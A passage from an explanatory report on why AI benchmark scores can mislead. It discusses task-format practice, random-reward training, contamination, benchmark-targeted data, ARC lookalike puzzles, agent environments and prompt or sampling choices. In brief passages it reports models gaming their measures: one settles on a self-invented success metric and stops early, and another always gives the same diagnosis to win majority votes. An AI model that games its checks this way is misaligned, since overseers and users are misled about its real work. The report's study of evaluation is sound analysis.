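They then compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model that its developer had specialised in mathematics, with versions that research groups had fine-tuned to reason better. In published scores, the tuned versions led by 27 points on average. After the two-stage practice, the lead nearly disappeared, and the base model beat several of the tuned versions. The gaps were also small for a 1.5-billion-parameter version and across four sets of mathematics problems. The result was similar with Llama. After practice, a base model's score on MATH500 rose from 0.6% to 40.5%, while its tuned counterpart's fell from 50.0% to 46.3%,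 which narrowed the gap from 49 points to about 6.

The DeepSeek-R1-Distill models were an exception, keeping a consistent lead after the practice. Their developer had trained them on solutions written by a much stronger model, a process called distillation. Wang and Heckel take this lasting lead as evidence that distillation from a strong teacher can improve reasoning in a way that familiarity with the task does not explain. The exception also shows that the method does not force every model to the same score.

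A model can also score below its ability because the form of the task is unfamiliar. MIMIC-CDM tests whether a model can name a patient's illness from the medical history, examination, laboratory results and imaging reports. It has no training set, and doctors would have to write one. Gemma-3-1B, a small general model, scored 21.9%, which is worse than guessing, and 42.3% after practice. MedGemma-3-4B, a medical model, rose from 69.4% to 86%, and two Qwen3 models became about as accurate as the doctors in an earlier study.

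The method needs its first stage. On the same benchmark, one model trained without it learned to diagnose appendicitis in 99.93% of its replies, because always giving the same answer is an easy way to agree with the majority. Majority voting is also unsuitable for tasks such as programming, where two correct solutions may look quite different.

### Rewards that contain no mathematics

In 2025, several research groups obtained large gains from reinforcement learning that gave the model hardly any information about mathematics. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) started with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which scored 49.4% on MATH500. Training with rewards for correct answers added 29.1 points, random rewards added 21.4, and rewards for any boxed answer, right or wrong, added 13.8. Random rewards carry no information about which answers are correct, so the training must have brought out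 something already in the model.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, found that training on one well-chosen problem raised the 1.5-billion-parameter version from 36.0% to 73.6% on MATH500, as much as training on about 1,200 problems. To measure how much of such a gain comes from format, they trained the model on a single problem about the pressure of wind on a sail. It reached 72.8% when they rewarded correct answers, and 65.4% when they rewarded any reply from which the grading program could extract an answer. The format reward therefore produced about four-fifths of the gain on MATH500. On average over six mathematics benchmarks, it produced about two-thirds.

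Putting the sail problem in the prompt as a worked example had a similar effect without any training. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 51.0% with no example, 75.4% with the example, and 79.2% after reinforcement learning on the same problem.

Wang and colleagues tested whether the untrained model had been solving problems correctly but failing to box the answers. They asked a second model whether the correct answer appeared anywhere in each reply. By that measure the untrained model scored 35.8%, almost the same as its official 36.0%, so most of its missing points were on problems where it never gave the correct answer. Learning to finish with a boxed answer must therefore have changed how the model worked through the problems, perhaps by making it finish more of them.

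In other models, much of the gain comes from presentation. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, graded every reply from a small Qwen model twice, once requiring the correct layout and once ignoring it. Brief reinforcement learning raised the share of replies with the correct layout from 9% to 53%, and the score that required it from 5.0% to 17.5%. The score that ignored layout changed much less. With 2,000 more training steps, however, that score rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, so longer training also made the model somewhat better at reaching the right answer.

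Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, took the idea further by replacing the mathematics problems in the training prompts with random text and giving rewards at random. They kept only an instruction to solve the problem, show the reasoning and put the final answer on a marked line. An OLMo model that started at 20.5% on arithmetic problems reached 68.5% in the best of 32 runs. When they removed the instruction as well, no run rose above 23%. The best run overstates the typical gain, but the contrast shows that training on a description of the task, without any actual problems, can be enough to raise scores.

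Some of the reported gains may be smaller than they look because the starting scores were too low. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning, including the two from 2025 on random rewards and single examples. In most of them, the score before training was well below the one that the model's developer or a standard evaluation had obtained. In quite a few, the trained model scored lower than the original model did when tested properly. Fixing the prompt, the length limit or the program that extracts answers could have produced much of the improvement.

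Format does not explain all of the gain. Shao and colleagues found that random rewards raised scores more than format rewards did, which would be odd if the model were learning only to use the box. Qwen2.5-Math often reasons by writing computer code, although it cannot run the code. Its accuracy was 60.9% when it wrote code and 28.0% when it did not, and training with any of the rewards made it write code more often. The same uninformative rewards did little for most Llama and OLMo models and made some of them worse. A later version of *Spurious Rewards* argues that a feature of the training algorithm strengthens whatever the model already tended to do, even when the rewards carry no information.

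Contamination is another possible cause. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60% of each MATH500 problem, could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model of similar size. If the model had memorised test items, almost any training might help it recall them. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found steady improvement on newly generated calculations only with correct rewards, and attributed the small, unstable gains from other rewards to format learning. But Mao and colleagues also obtained large gains from random rewards on synthetic problems, so leaked items cannot fully explain the effect. *Checking the Checkers* treats the question as open, partly because the competing studies used different prompts, models and training settings.

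### What equal training removes

Giving every model the same practice is meant to cancel out differences in familiarity with the form of the task. The practice could also teach the ability that the benchmark is meant to measure. If it does, models that score the same afterward may have differed in that ability beforehand.

This is unlikely to be a serious problem for the MMLU result. According to Wang and Heckel, the practice questions were largely reading comprehension, which would not have taught the older models much law or chemistry. More importantly, the newer models' lead also disappeared when the researchers changed the questions to completion form without training any models.

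The GSM8K result is harder to interpret. The practice material was 600,000 mathematics problems, from which a model can learn arithmetic as well as how to lay out an answer. An older model may have caught up because it acquired a skill it had lacked. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues would still be right that newer models led because of task-specific training, since their definition includes any use of knowledge about the task. But that would not make the 19-point lead illusory, because a model that has learned arithmetic from suitable data has a real skill.

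Wang and Heckel's method is less open to this objection, because one solved problem cannot teach much mathematics. However, the second stage does more than teach a format. Suppose a model gets a problem right in 40% of its attempts and makes a different mistake each time it fails. The correct answer wins the vote, and training on the votes makes the model give it more consistently. The score rises even though the model already answered in the right format. On MATH500, the second stage alone helped more than the first stage alone, so a good part of the base model's improvement may have come from this gain in consistency.

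Whether greater consistency counts as a new ability depends on how people will use the model. Du and colleagues examined 29 GSM8K problems that a model answered wrongly before reinforcement learning and correctly afterwards. The original model solved every one at least once in 64 attempts, though only 23.5% of its attempts succeeded, so reinforcement learning had not made any of these problems newly solvable. A customer who asks once would still notice a large improvement, so dismissing the gain as an artefact of the test would be misleading.

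Qwen2.5-Math also appears to have memorised parts of MATH500, which makes the 27-point result harder to interpret. The base model and its tuned versions would all retain the memorised material, and practice might help them recall the same answers. Memorisation is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, given the findings on Llama and the clinical cases, but the exact size of the effect on MATH500 is doubtful.

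Equal practice might also hide real differences. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues acknowledge that their causal argument assumes saturation, meaning that beyond some point more practice on a task stops helping. Under this assumption, a model that began with a lot of practice and one that began with none can end up equally prepared. If the assumption is wrong, the newer models may still have been better prepared after the extra training. In the causal analysis, the newer models' estimated lead after accounting for practice was about zero on both benchmarks, with standard errors of 0.9 points for MMLU and 3.2 for GSM8K. By the usual rule of two standard errors, newer models could really have been better by up to about 2 points on MMLU and 6 on GSM8K.

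The models still differed after the practice. Those with more pretraining computation did better, the distilled models kept their lead, and some of the newer models' advantage remained on MMLU-Pro and the hardest MATH problems. The practice mainly removed the differences that had made the benchmarks give conflicting results.

The result also depends on the kind of practice. Mao and colleagues took two versions of the same OLMo model, saved at different points in its pretraining, which both scored 3.5% on arithmetic problems. They then trained both with the same reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct answers. Despite the equal starting scores, the best run of one version reached 8.5% and the best run of the other reached 55%. Mao and colleagues therefore define a model's "reachability" only in relation to a particular training method, the information it supplies and the amount of training.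 A score after equal practice needs the same qualifications, because another method might favour a different model.

For a hospital choosing between diagnostic models, the score after practice on the task's format is the better guide if the hospital plans to fine-tune the model on its own records. If it will use the model as delivered, it needs the score from before that practice, because a model that fails when the task is unfamiliar will fail in the same way on the hospital's patients. That earlier score is useful only if the benchmark presents cases in the form the hospital's doctors will use.

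## Training data made to resemble the benchmark

Practising a benchmark's task format teaches a model how to answer. A developer can also train the model on the benchmark's subject matter, using material that includes none of the test items. Some developers find this material in existing text. Others generate new tasks that resemble the benchmark's, or build environments where an agent can practise.

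### Selecting text that resembles a benchmark

The web contains far more text than most developers want to train on, so they filter it. Researchers working mostly at Apple tested what happens when the filter openly favours text that resembles benchmark questions, in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025). Their method, benchmark-targeted ranking, has six steps:

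1. Collect example questions from the training sets of the chosen benchmarks. The main experiment used more than 14,000 questions from ten benchmarks, including MMLU and HellaSwag.
2. Take a sample of 10 million documents from the web collection, which is less than 0.1% of the total.
3. Use a small language model to turn each question and document into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers.
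4. For each question, rank the sampled documents by similarity. A document's score depends on the best rank it reaches for any question.
5. Train a fast classifier to tell the top-scoring tenth of the sample from the rest.
6. Run the classifier on the whole collection and keep the top tenth of the text.

Because of the fourth step, a document that closely matches one question scores higher than a document that vaguely resembles thousands. When the researchers scored documents by their average match instead, the resulting model's accuracy on the ten benchmarks was 58.2% rather than 62.2%.

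The selected text does not closely copy the test questions. Even the top-ranked documents had a similarity of only about 0.5 to the nearest question, on a scale where identical texts score 1. The researchers also searched one of their two web collections for documents that shared long runs of words with the test questions, and removing these lowered accuracy by just 0.2 of a percentage point. They then tried using the real test questions as targets for selecting data, in place of the training questions. Accuracy was 62.4% with the test questions and 62.3% with the training questions. Keeping the test questions secret would therefore have made almost no difference, because the public training questions were about as useful for choosing the data.

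The researchers trained more than 500 models to measure the gain at different scales. Models trained on the targeted text needed 35–55% as much computation to reach the same scores as models trained on text from the best existing filters. The difference looks smaller in points. A 7-billion-parameter model averaged 66.5% on the ten benchmarks with the targeted text, compared with 64.8% for a strong existing filter, DCLM-Baseline, and 63.3% with no filter of this kind.

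The same model did worse on 39 benchmarks that the researchers had not targeted. It averaged 44.2%, while the model trained with DCLM-Baseline averaged 46.3%. This 2.1-point loss was larger than its 1.7-point gain on the targeted benchmarks. The researchers kept a fixed tenth of the text, so choosing more of one kind meant choosing less of another.

The loss may be somewhat exaggerated, because the rival model may have had a small advantage of its own. The 39 benchmarks came from the test suite of the project that built DCLM-Baseline, and that project chose its filter by trying candidates and checking the benchmark scores.

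Targeting a single benchmark had a much stronger effect. In smaller training runs, a model whose data resembled HellaSwag, the common-sense test, scored 61.5% on HellaSwag but only 28.7% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%. A model whose data resembled MMLU scored 53.0% on MMLU. Someone who saw only the first model's HellaSwag score could not tell that it did little better than guessing on MMLU.

The researchers then did the reverse, choosing text that resembled the 39 other benchmarks, without using the original ten to select data, and testing the model on those ten. It averaged 65.0%, slightly above DCLM-Baseline. Accuracy did not improve as the number of targeted benchmarks grew to about five, but it rose steadily after that. Targeting can therefore produce a generally capable model if the targets are varied enough.

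Few developers describe a filter this explicit, but many do something similar by trial and error. They divide their data into groups such as web pages, code and scientific papers, train small models on different mixtures, and keep the one that scores best on benchmarks. After repeated benchmark tests, DCLM-Baseline's developers also chose to favour text that resembles answers from a Reddit forum for simple explanations or examples from a collection of instructions with responses.

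A developer can also add a benchmark's official training problems late in pretraining, when the model has already learned most of its general knowledge. This is effectively fine-tuning, but the developer may still call the result a base model. Readers comparing it with other models may then assume it had no special preparation.

### What o3 learned from the public ARC puzzles

This approach is harder to use on the ARC-AGI tests, because their designers wanted every puzzle to follow a rule that the test-taker has not met before. Language models did poorly on the first version for several years, with GPT-3 scoring 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scoring 5% in 2024. Competition entrants did better with specialised programs, reaching about 20% on the private set in 2020 and 53.5% in 2024.

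In December 2024, an early version of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on the semi-private set with six attempts at each puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) called this a breakthrough in adapting to unfamiliar tasks. It also disclosed that OpenAI had trained the model on 75% of the public training set, or about 300 puzzles, and that nobody outside the company had tested a version without this training.

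The training broke no rule. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) write in *ARC Prize 2025* that the public training puzzles are meant to show the format and teach systems basic concepts, such as objects and simple geometry, that the other puzzles require. An OpenAI employee said at the time that the puzzles were a tiny fraction of o3's training data and that the company had not tuned the finished model further for the test. Three hundred puzzles also seem far too few to cover the rules in the hidden set.

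OpenAI said it had not trained the version of o3 it released in April 2025 directly on ARC-AGI. That version scored 41% at its low reasoning setting and 53% at medium. At medium it also returned no result for seven of the 100 puzzles, which the testers counted as wrong. Solving all seven would have raised its score only to 60%, so the earlier version was clearly better at the test. The comparison can't show how much of that lead came from training on the 300 puzzles, because the two versions differed in other ways. According to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), the released version was a different model with less computation available for each puzzle, and OpenAI had added image input and tuned it for use in products.

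### Generating lookalike puzzles

A developer who finds 300 puzzles too few can make more training tasks that resemble the benchmark's items. These tasks are called lookalike data, and the winning entry in the 2025 ARC Prize competition relied heavily on them.

The competition ran on ARC-AGI-2, and its organisers strictly limited how much computing each entry could use. Long chains of reasoning during the test were therefore too slow. Ivan Sorokin and Jean-Francois Puget, two researchers at the chip company NVIDIA, dealt with this by doing most of the reasoning beforehand. They used large open models to break puzzles down into concepts and combine the concepts into new puzzles. The public files of their team, NVARC, include 103,000 synthetic puzzles and a larger collection of 3.2 million augmented puzzles. (Augmentation usually means rotating, reflecting or recolouring an existing puzzle.)

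They then trained a small, 4-billion-parameter model on this material. During the test, the model also trained briefly on the few solved examples that come with each puzzle, a technique called test-time training. According to NVIDIA, the final models "only needed to recognize and adapt patterns" instead of doing a full search for the rule.

NVARC's entry scored 24.03% on the private set and cost about 20 cents per puzzle to run. The runner-up scored 16.53%. The two entries used different kinds of model, and NVARC had also improved on the previous year's winning method, so the gap does not measure the value of the lookalike puzzles. The result does show that a developer can openly prepare for a secret test on a large scale and win with a fairly small model. Other entrants have used the same approach. *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a solver whose developers generated more than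 2.3 million puzzles because the 1,120 public ones were too few to train a large model.

*ARC-AGI-3* describes how a company with more computing power can turn this into a loop. The company has a model invent puzzles like the public ones and then solve them. A program checks the solutions, and the company trains the model on the reasoning that led to correct answers. The improved model can then solve puzzles it failed before, and the company repeats the process.

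The loop works because a computer can check the answers. If the model writes each new puzzle as a short program that turns an input grid into an output grid, running the program gives the correct answer, so the company needs no human to solve the puzzle. This would be much harder for a test of essay writing.

### Why a private set does not catch it

A private test set reveals when a model has memorised the public items, because the model does well on the public puzzles and badly on the private ones. But if the designers made both sets in the same way, a model trained on a huge number of similar puzzles will do well on both.

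If every puzzle in a test combines two operations from a stock of 50, such as reflecting a shape and filling an enclosed area, there are 2,500 possible ordered pairs. A developer who generates a million puzzles at random will cover each pair about 400 times. A model trained on them will have practised every pair used in the private puzzles, though the details of those puzzles will be new. With four operations per puzzle, there are 6.25 million possible sequences, and a million practice puzzles can cover at most 16% of them.

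Real ARC puzzles are more varied than this, since their designers tried to give each one its own logic. But *ARC-AGI-3* argues that millions of generated puzzles can cover the range of possible puzzles densely enough to reduce or remove a model's need to adapt to anything new during the test. A high score on the private set would then show that the model is good at ARC puzzles, but would no longer be strong evidence that it can work out unfamiliar rules, which the test was meant to measure.

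Scores on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 fit this explanation, but they also fit others. ARC-AGI-2 puzzles take an average of 2.7 steps to transform a grid, compared with 1.3 in ARC-AGI-1. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) compared seven systems' scores on both versions. Most of the general-purpose models lost 40–63% of their score on the harder version, while the specialised competition winners lost 70–77%.

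Some of this drop reflects harder puzzles. The average person's accuracy also fell, from 76% to 60%, a relative drop of 21%, compared with 23% for the best public entry. The competition winners also had much less computing power than the commercial models, which alone could have hurt them more on longer puzzles. The figures are therefore weak evidence that specialised practice fails to transfer.

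### Gemini 3 and the colour code

The organisers of the ARC tests believe that leading commercial models have also been trained extensively on similar tasks. Their best-known evidence comes from a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think.

ARC puzzles are grids of coloured squares, which language models usually receive as grids of digits. By convention, 3 stands for green and 6 for magenta. The organisers' prompt did not mention ARC-AGI or colours, yet the model's reasoning included the phrases "Target is Green (3)" and "Pattern is Magenta (6)". Nothing about the digit 6 suggests magenta, so the model must have learned the colour code in training and recognised the format from the digits alone.

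ARC Prize (2025) concluded that ARC data was well represented in the model. It called the effect "overfitting on knowledge" and said it was happening "either incidentally or intentionally, we cannot tell". The trace would look the same whether Google had trained the model on millions of lookalikes or the model had learned the code from ordinary web text, since the public puzzles, the software for displaying them and many discussions of them are online. Outsiders would need Google's training records to find out which happened.

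The colour code also doesn't show how many points the exposure added. A model could know the code and still have to work out each puzzle's rule from scratch. Chollet and colleagues believe this kind of overfitting helps models solve the puzzles, but say they can't quantify the effect.

An appendix to *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) reports a small experiment that replaced each digit in the public evaluation puzzles with a symbol, such as an exclamation mark for 0 and an at sign for 3. The rules stayed the same, and a person who saw the grids in colour would not notice any change. GPT-5.2's accuracy fell substantially on both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. The researchers suggest that training on ARC puzzles had fitted the model to the usual digits, and that some of its methods may rely on the digits' numerical values.

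The experiment changed a feature that should be irrelevant, but the result has more than one possible cause. The puzzles were public, so the model may have seen them with their solutions. Language models may also process digits in a grid more easily than punctuation, even if they have never seen ARC. Testing a model with little exposure to the puzzles on the same two versions would help separate these effects.

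### Practice environments for agents

Agents learn by acting, so they need a different kind of practice material. A coding agent has to open files, run commands, read error messages and try again. Its developer must therefore supply a working computer system for each task, as well as instructions.

Terminal-Bench is a public benchmark that can serve as a template for training data. It tests how well agents work in a terminal, the text window for typing commands to a computer. According to *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026), a paper from NVIDIA, version 2.0 contains 89 hand-made tasks in areas such as software engineering, security and data science. Each task is a folder with a written instruction, a sealed virtual computer, a set of tests that check the result, and a sample solution. The benchmark's makers also released an agent harness called Terminus 2. Anyone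 can produce thousands of new folders with the same layout and collect practice runs in the same harness.

*Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (Zou, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated system for making training tasks that resemble a benchmark's. One agent reads documentation, code and reports of real problems to find a suitable piece of professional work. Another builds the task folder. A third, which has not seen the solution or the hidden tests, attempts the task. If it succeeds too easily because the folder already contains part of the work, the system rebuilds the task and tries again.

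One task asked the agent to calibrate data from a radio telescope. In the first version, the folder included a tool that did the numerical fitting, so the agent only had to run it. The system removed that part of the tool, and the next agent had to write its own fitting method and revise it when the errors were too large. The third agent solved both versions, so recording only whether it succeeded would not have revealed the difference.

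The system produced 1,535 tasks across 25 fields, from payroll to astronomy. The researchers recorded a large model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, working through the tasks in Terminus 2, and used 2,852 of the recordings to fine-tune Qwen3.5-27B. The recordings averaged about 53 turns, compared with averages of 4 to 16 for nine rival collections.

The researchers also checked whether any of their tasks copied the tests. They compared the task descriptions with 3,251 items from the benchmarks they planned to use and found no shared run of 13 or more words or symbols. They then had another model read the 190 most similar pairs in full. It found no copies or close paraphrases, so they had nothing to remove. This is good evidence against contamination, but the check was only for reused tasks and did not cover the shared folder layout and harness.

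The fine-tuned model improved on all 12 benchmarks. The table gives a selection, in percentages.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Before | After | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Work in a terminal | 46.8 | 60.7 | 13.9 |
| AutomationBench | Automating business tasks | 5.5 | 17.2 | 11.7 |
| VitaBench | Arranging deliveries, services and travel | 20.5 | 31.8 | 11.3 |
| τ²-bench Airline | Airline customer service | 79.0 | 84.5 | 5.5 |
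| τ²-bench Retail | Retail customer service | 84.9 | 87.5 | 2.6 |
| AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 86.7 | 93.3 | 6.6 |
| GSM8K | School arithmetic | 96.3 | 97.3 | 1.0 |

The gains on AutomationBench and VitaBench are nearly as large as the gain on Terminal-Bench. Neither benchmark uses Terminal-Bench's folders, and Zou and colleagues tested AutomationBench with its own official set of tools, so familiarity with Terminal-Bench's layout cannot easily explain those gains. The mathematics gains are less impressive than they look, because AIME 2025 has only 30 problems and 6.6 points equals about two problems.

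### Does the practice teach a real skill?

Supporters of targeted practice can point to results like these. If a benchmark consists of realistic work, building similar tasks and training a model on them may simply be a good way to teach the work. A medical student who practises on simulated patients will do better in an exam that uses them, and will probably also become a better doctor.

Several other groups have found that terminal practice also helps models with different kinds of tasks. *Tmax* (2026) describes a collection of 13,565 practice environments that improved models on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and also on SWE-bench Verified and competition mathematics. The models improved in different harnesses too, which suggests that they had learned more than how to use one harness.

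*LiteCoder-Terminal* (2026) also reports gains on SWE-bench, although its makers had not designed their data for that test. They used the same harness for both kinds of task, so some of the gain may come from training on that harness.

In *Terminal-World* (2026), a model trained on 5,700 terminal recordings matched or beat a rival on five tests outside the terminal, in areas such as mathematics, table analysis and database queries. The rival's training data included an extra 226,300 examples of mathematics, code and software engineering. Terminal practice seems to have taught the first model some of what the rival's developers had tried to teach with those examples, although the two models' terminal recordings also differed in quality.

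The gains can be small. *Endless Terminals* (2026) describes training tasks generated before Terminal-Bench 2.0 came out, so the tasks could not have been copied from it. Reinforcement learning on these tasks raised three small models' scores on the benchmark from 0.0% to 2.2%, from 2.2% to 3.4% and from 1.1% to 6.7%. The benchmark has 89 tasks, so the largest gain is about five more tasks solved.

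The quality of training environments may matter more than their number. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) removed poor environments from the *Tmax* collection and improved how the remaining ones checked an agent's work. With fewer than 30% of the original environments, reinforcement learning produced a 30% larger gain on Terminal-Bench 2.1 on average. If the models had been learning mainly by covering as many types of test task as possible, removing most of the environments should have reduced the gain.

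Zou and colleagues' evidence has two important gaps. Their fine-tuned model learned from recordings of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and copying a capable teacher can improve a model in many areas, as the distilled models in Wang and Heckel's experiments suggest. Zou and colleagues also didn't train a second copy of Qwen on equally good recordings of the same work in a different layout and harness. If such a copy did just as well on AutomationBench but several points worse on Terminal-Bench, that shortfall would show how much of the 13.9-point gain came from matching the benchmark's design.

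Four longer research tasks suggest what the model may have learned. In one, the model had to combine several partial 3D scans of a scene into a complete one. The original Qwen model invented its own measure of success, scored well on it and stopped after 12 minutes. The fine-tuned model found that a similar measure mostly rewarded copying a single scan, devised a better check and kept working for the full 12 hours. It scored 49.0 out of 100 on the hidden test, compared with 21.9 for the original. Persistence and questioning convenient measures would be useful in many jobs. However, each model ran only once per task, and the harness was based on Terminus 2, so the fine-tuned model was again working in a familiar setting.

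All of this evidence comes from groups that published their methods. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* describes the design of the leading developers' training environments as "largely undisclosed". OpenAI's statement about the 300 ARC puzzles is one of the few specific admissions by a leading developer, and it covers only one benchmark and an unreleased version of one model. Buyers of most commercial models cannot find out whether a high score on an agent test followed training on many kinds of work, like the 25 fields in Zou and colleagues' collection, or on thousands of close variations of the test's own tasks.

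## Choosing prompts, samples and effort for the test

After training, a developer can still raise a model's score by choosing the prompts, number of attempts and amount of reasoning that bring out its existing abilities. This is called elicitation, and these choices matter even if the model has no tools.

### One test, three scores

In 2023, users of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, noticed that Meta's LLaMA scored far lower on MMLU there than in Meta's own paper. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* traced the difference to the testing software. Three public programs gave LLaMA-65B the same questions, each with five solved examples, and reported scores of 63.6%, 63.7% and 48.8%. A rival model, Falcon-40B, scored about 7 points below LLaMA in the first two programs and 4 points above it in the third.

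The prompts differed only slightly. The third program left out the line naming the subject and put the word "Choices" before the options. The programs differed more in how they obtained an answer. The first compared the probabilities that the model gave to the four letters, so the model could not answer anything else. The second took whatever the model was most likely to write next and gave a point only if it was the correct letter. The third compared the probabilities of the full answers, including their text. The third program's method probably caused most of the gap, since the first two programs agreed closely. Volunteers later changed the third program to match the original.

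Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of layout alone in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*. They kept the instructions and examples the same but varied the capital letters, spacing, separators and numbering. Across 53 tasks, with ten random layouts for each, the median gap between the best and worst layout was 7.5 points. The largest gap they found was 76 points, for LLaMA-2-13B. Larger models and more worked examples did not remove the effect.

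A prompt layout that suited one model often did not suit another. If one of two LLaMA-2 models led the other by at least 2 points with one layout, there was a 14% chance that a different layout would put the other model ahead by at least 2 points. Giving every model the same prompt therefore doesn't guarantee a fair comparison.

### Gemini's 32 samples

In December 2023, Google announced that Gemini Ultra was the first model to beat human experts on MMLU, with 90.04% against an estimated 89.8% for the experts. For this score, the model wrote out its reasoning and answer 32 times for each question. If enough of the answers agreed, Google scored the most common one. Otherwise, it scored a single answer that the model gave without written reasoning. Google chose the required level of agreement using a separate set of questions.

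On the MMLU benchmark, the choice of method determined whether Gemini Ultra or OpenAI's GPT-4 scored higher. With the usual five examples, GPT-4 led by 86.4% to 83.7%. With the 32-sample method, Gemini led by 90.04% to 87.29%. Google's technical report, *Gemini* (2023), gives all four scores, but a Google blog post compared Gemini's 32-sample score with GPT-4's five-example score. Mai and Liang (2024), in *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM*, called this "not a controlled comparison".

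In an appendix to *Gemini*, a single direct answer scored 84.0%, and voting among 32 samples raised the score only to 85.0%. Adding the rule for when to trust the vote raised it to 90.0%.

Mai and Liang also tested 25 models with standard prompts. All eight closed models scored 1.4 to 5.0 points lower than their developers had reported, while 16 of the 17 open models came within 2 points of their reported scores. The closed models' developers may have used prompts that suited their models well, but the standard prompts may also have suited those models badly. Claude 3, for example, replied in full sentences until the testers told it to answer with a single letter.

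### How much wording matters now

Some of the reported sensitivity to prompts comes from how the answers are scored. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tried 12 prompts on ARC Challenge, the test of school-level questions. When the harness compared the probabilities of the options, Gemma-2, a 9-billion-parameter model, scored from 25% to 90% depending on the prompt. When another model judged its written replies instead, the standard deviation across prompts fell from 28 points to half a point. Human graders mostly agreed with the judge.

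A model's total score can stay stable across prompts even when its results on individual questions change. The human graders found that the model was either right with all 12 prompts or wrong with all 12 on 73% of the questions they checked. On GPQA-Diamond, the figure was only 52%.

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) measured larger effects from prompt changes that didn't alter the correct answer. The figures are the worst drop from each kind of change, averaged over six multiple-choice tests. Claude Opus 4.5 lost 6.5 points to typos and similar changes to words, but less than 2 points to stray characters, added context or paraphrasing. GPT-5, with its reasoning set to minimal, lost 9.3 points to changed words and 5.7 to paraphrasing. Asking Claude to reason step by step only reduced its average loss from the most damaging word changes from 2.8 points to 2.4. These drops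 matter to users who type carelessly, but they overstate what a developer could gain by rewording a prompt, because official test questions have few typos to correct.

Models that reason at length seem less sensitive to instructions. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, gave eight reasoning models 1,037 questions from the US law school admission test, using three different prompts. One just asked for the answer, one described an expert tutor and a detailed method, and one demanded a single letter. No model's accuracy differed significantly between prompts. The best models scored about 98%, which left little room for improvement, but the scores of two small models, at around 60%, also changed by no more than 1.5 points. Turning off the reasoning had a larger effect, lowering leading models' accuracy by up to 8 points.

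### Luck and settings in small tests

A model usually chooses its words partly at random, so its score changes from run to run. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025), Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues ran nine small reasoning models 20 times each on mathematics tests, changing only the random seed, the number that starts the sequence of random choices. On the smallest tests, such as the 30-problem AIME 2024, scores varied by 5 to 15 points.

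Averaging several runs reduced the effect of luck but not of the settings. Changing the temperature, which controls how often the model picks less likely words, moved the averages by up to 15 points, and changing the hardware moved them by up to 8. A low limit on output length also lowered scores, because models ran out of space before finishing. In one comparison of two public harnesses, one model scored 22.2% with the first and 17.7% with the second, while another model scored 26.6% with both.

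Differences this large can be mistaken for progress. The developers of the Open-RS models had reported strong gains from reinforcement learning, but over ten runs on AIME 2024, one of these models averaged 28.9% and the model it was built from averaged 28.7%. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten runs on tests this small. They also recommend choosing the best temperature for each model, then keeping it fixed across tests.

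### One answer, a vote or several chances

Evaluators can turn repeated attempts into a score in several ways:

| Method | When the model gets the point | Can a user do this without the answer key? |
|---|---|---|
| Single-sample accuracy (pass@1) | Its one attempt is correct | Yes |
| Majority vote | The most common answer is correct | Yes, if answers are easy to compare |
| Best-of-n | The attempt chosen by a selector is correct | Yes, with a suitable selector |
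| Pass@k | At least one of k attempts is correct | Only with another reliable way to check answers |

Developers often average single-sample accuracy over many runs. This makes the estimate more precise without raising the expected score, so a large number of samples is not in itself a sign of an inflated result.

A majority vote can raise the score. Suppose a question has two possible answers and each sample has a 60% chance of being right, independently of the others. The majority of five samples is right if three, four or five of them are right, which has a probability of

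10 × 0.6<sup>3</sup> × 0.4<sup>2</sup> + 5 × 0.6<sup>4</sup> × 0.4 + 0.6<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.68.

Voting therefore adds about 8 points. If each sample has only a 40% chance of being right, voting lowers the chance of success to 32%, because it makes the model's most frequent answer even more likely to be chosen.

Pass@k rises much faster. If each attempt at a problem has a 30% chance of success, at least one of five attempts succeeds about 83% of the time (1 − 0.7<sup>5</sup>). But someone still has to find the correct attempt. On a question with two possible answers, five coin flips would give a pass@5 of 97%.

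The selector in best-of-n is usually another model, like the verifier that Cobbe and colleagues used on GSM8K. In the same example, a perfect selector would score 83% and a random one 30%. A selector that picks a correct attempt in three-quarters of the cases where one exists would score about 62%. Ku trained a selector on 209 older law test questions with official explanations, and it improved a small model's results. Majority voting made no meaningful difference to any of the models.

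The calculations assume that attempts are independent and that every question is equally hard for the model. But a model that scores 60% may solve some questions every time and others never. If it always solves the same 60% of questions, neither voting nor extra attempts will raise its score.

A programmer can often get results close to pass@k by running each attempt against a good set of tests, and a mathematician can do so with a proof checker, but a patient who receives five different diagnoses has no comparable way to pick out the correct one.

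### Reasoning effort

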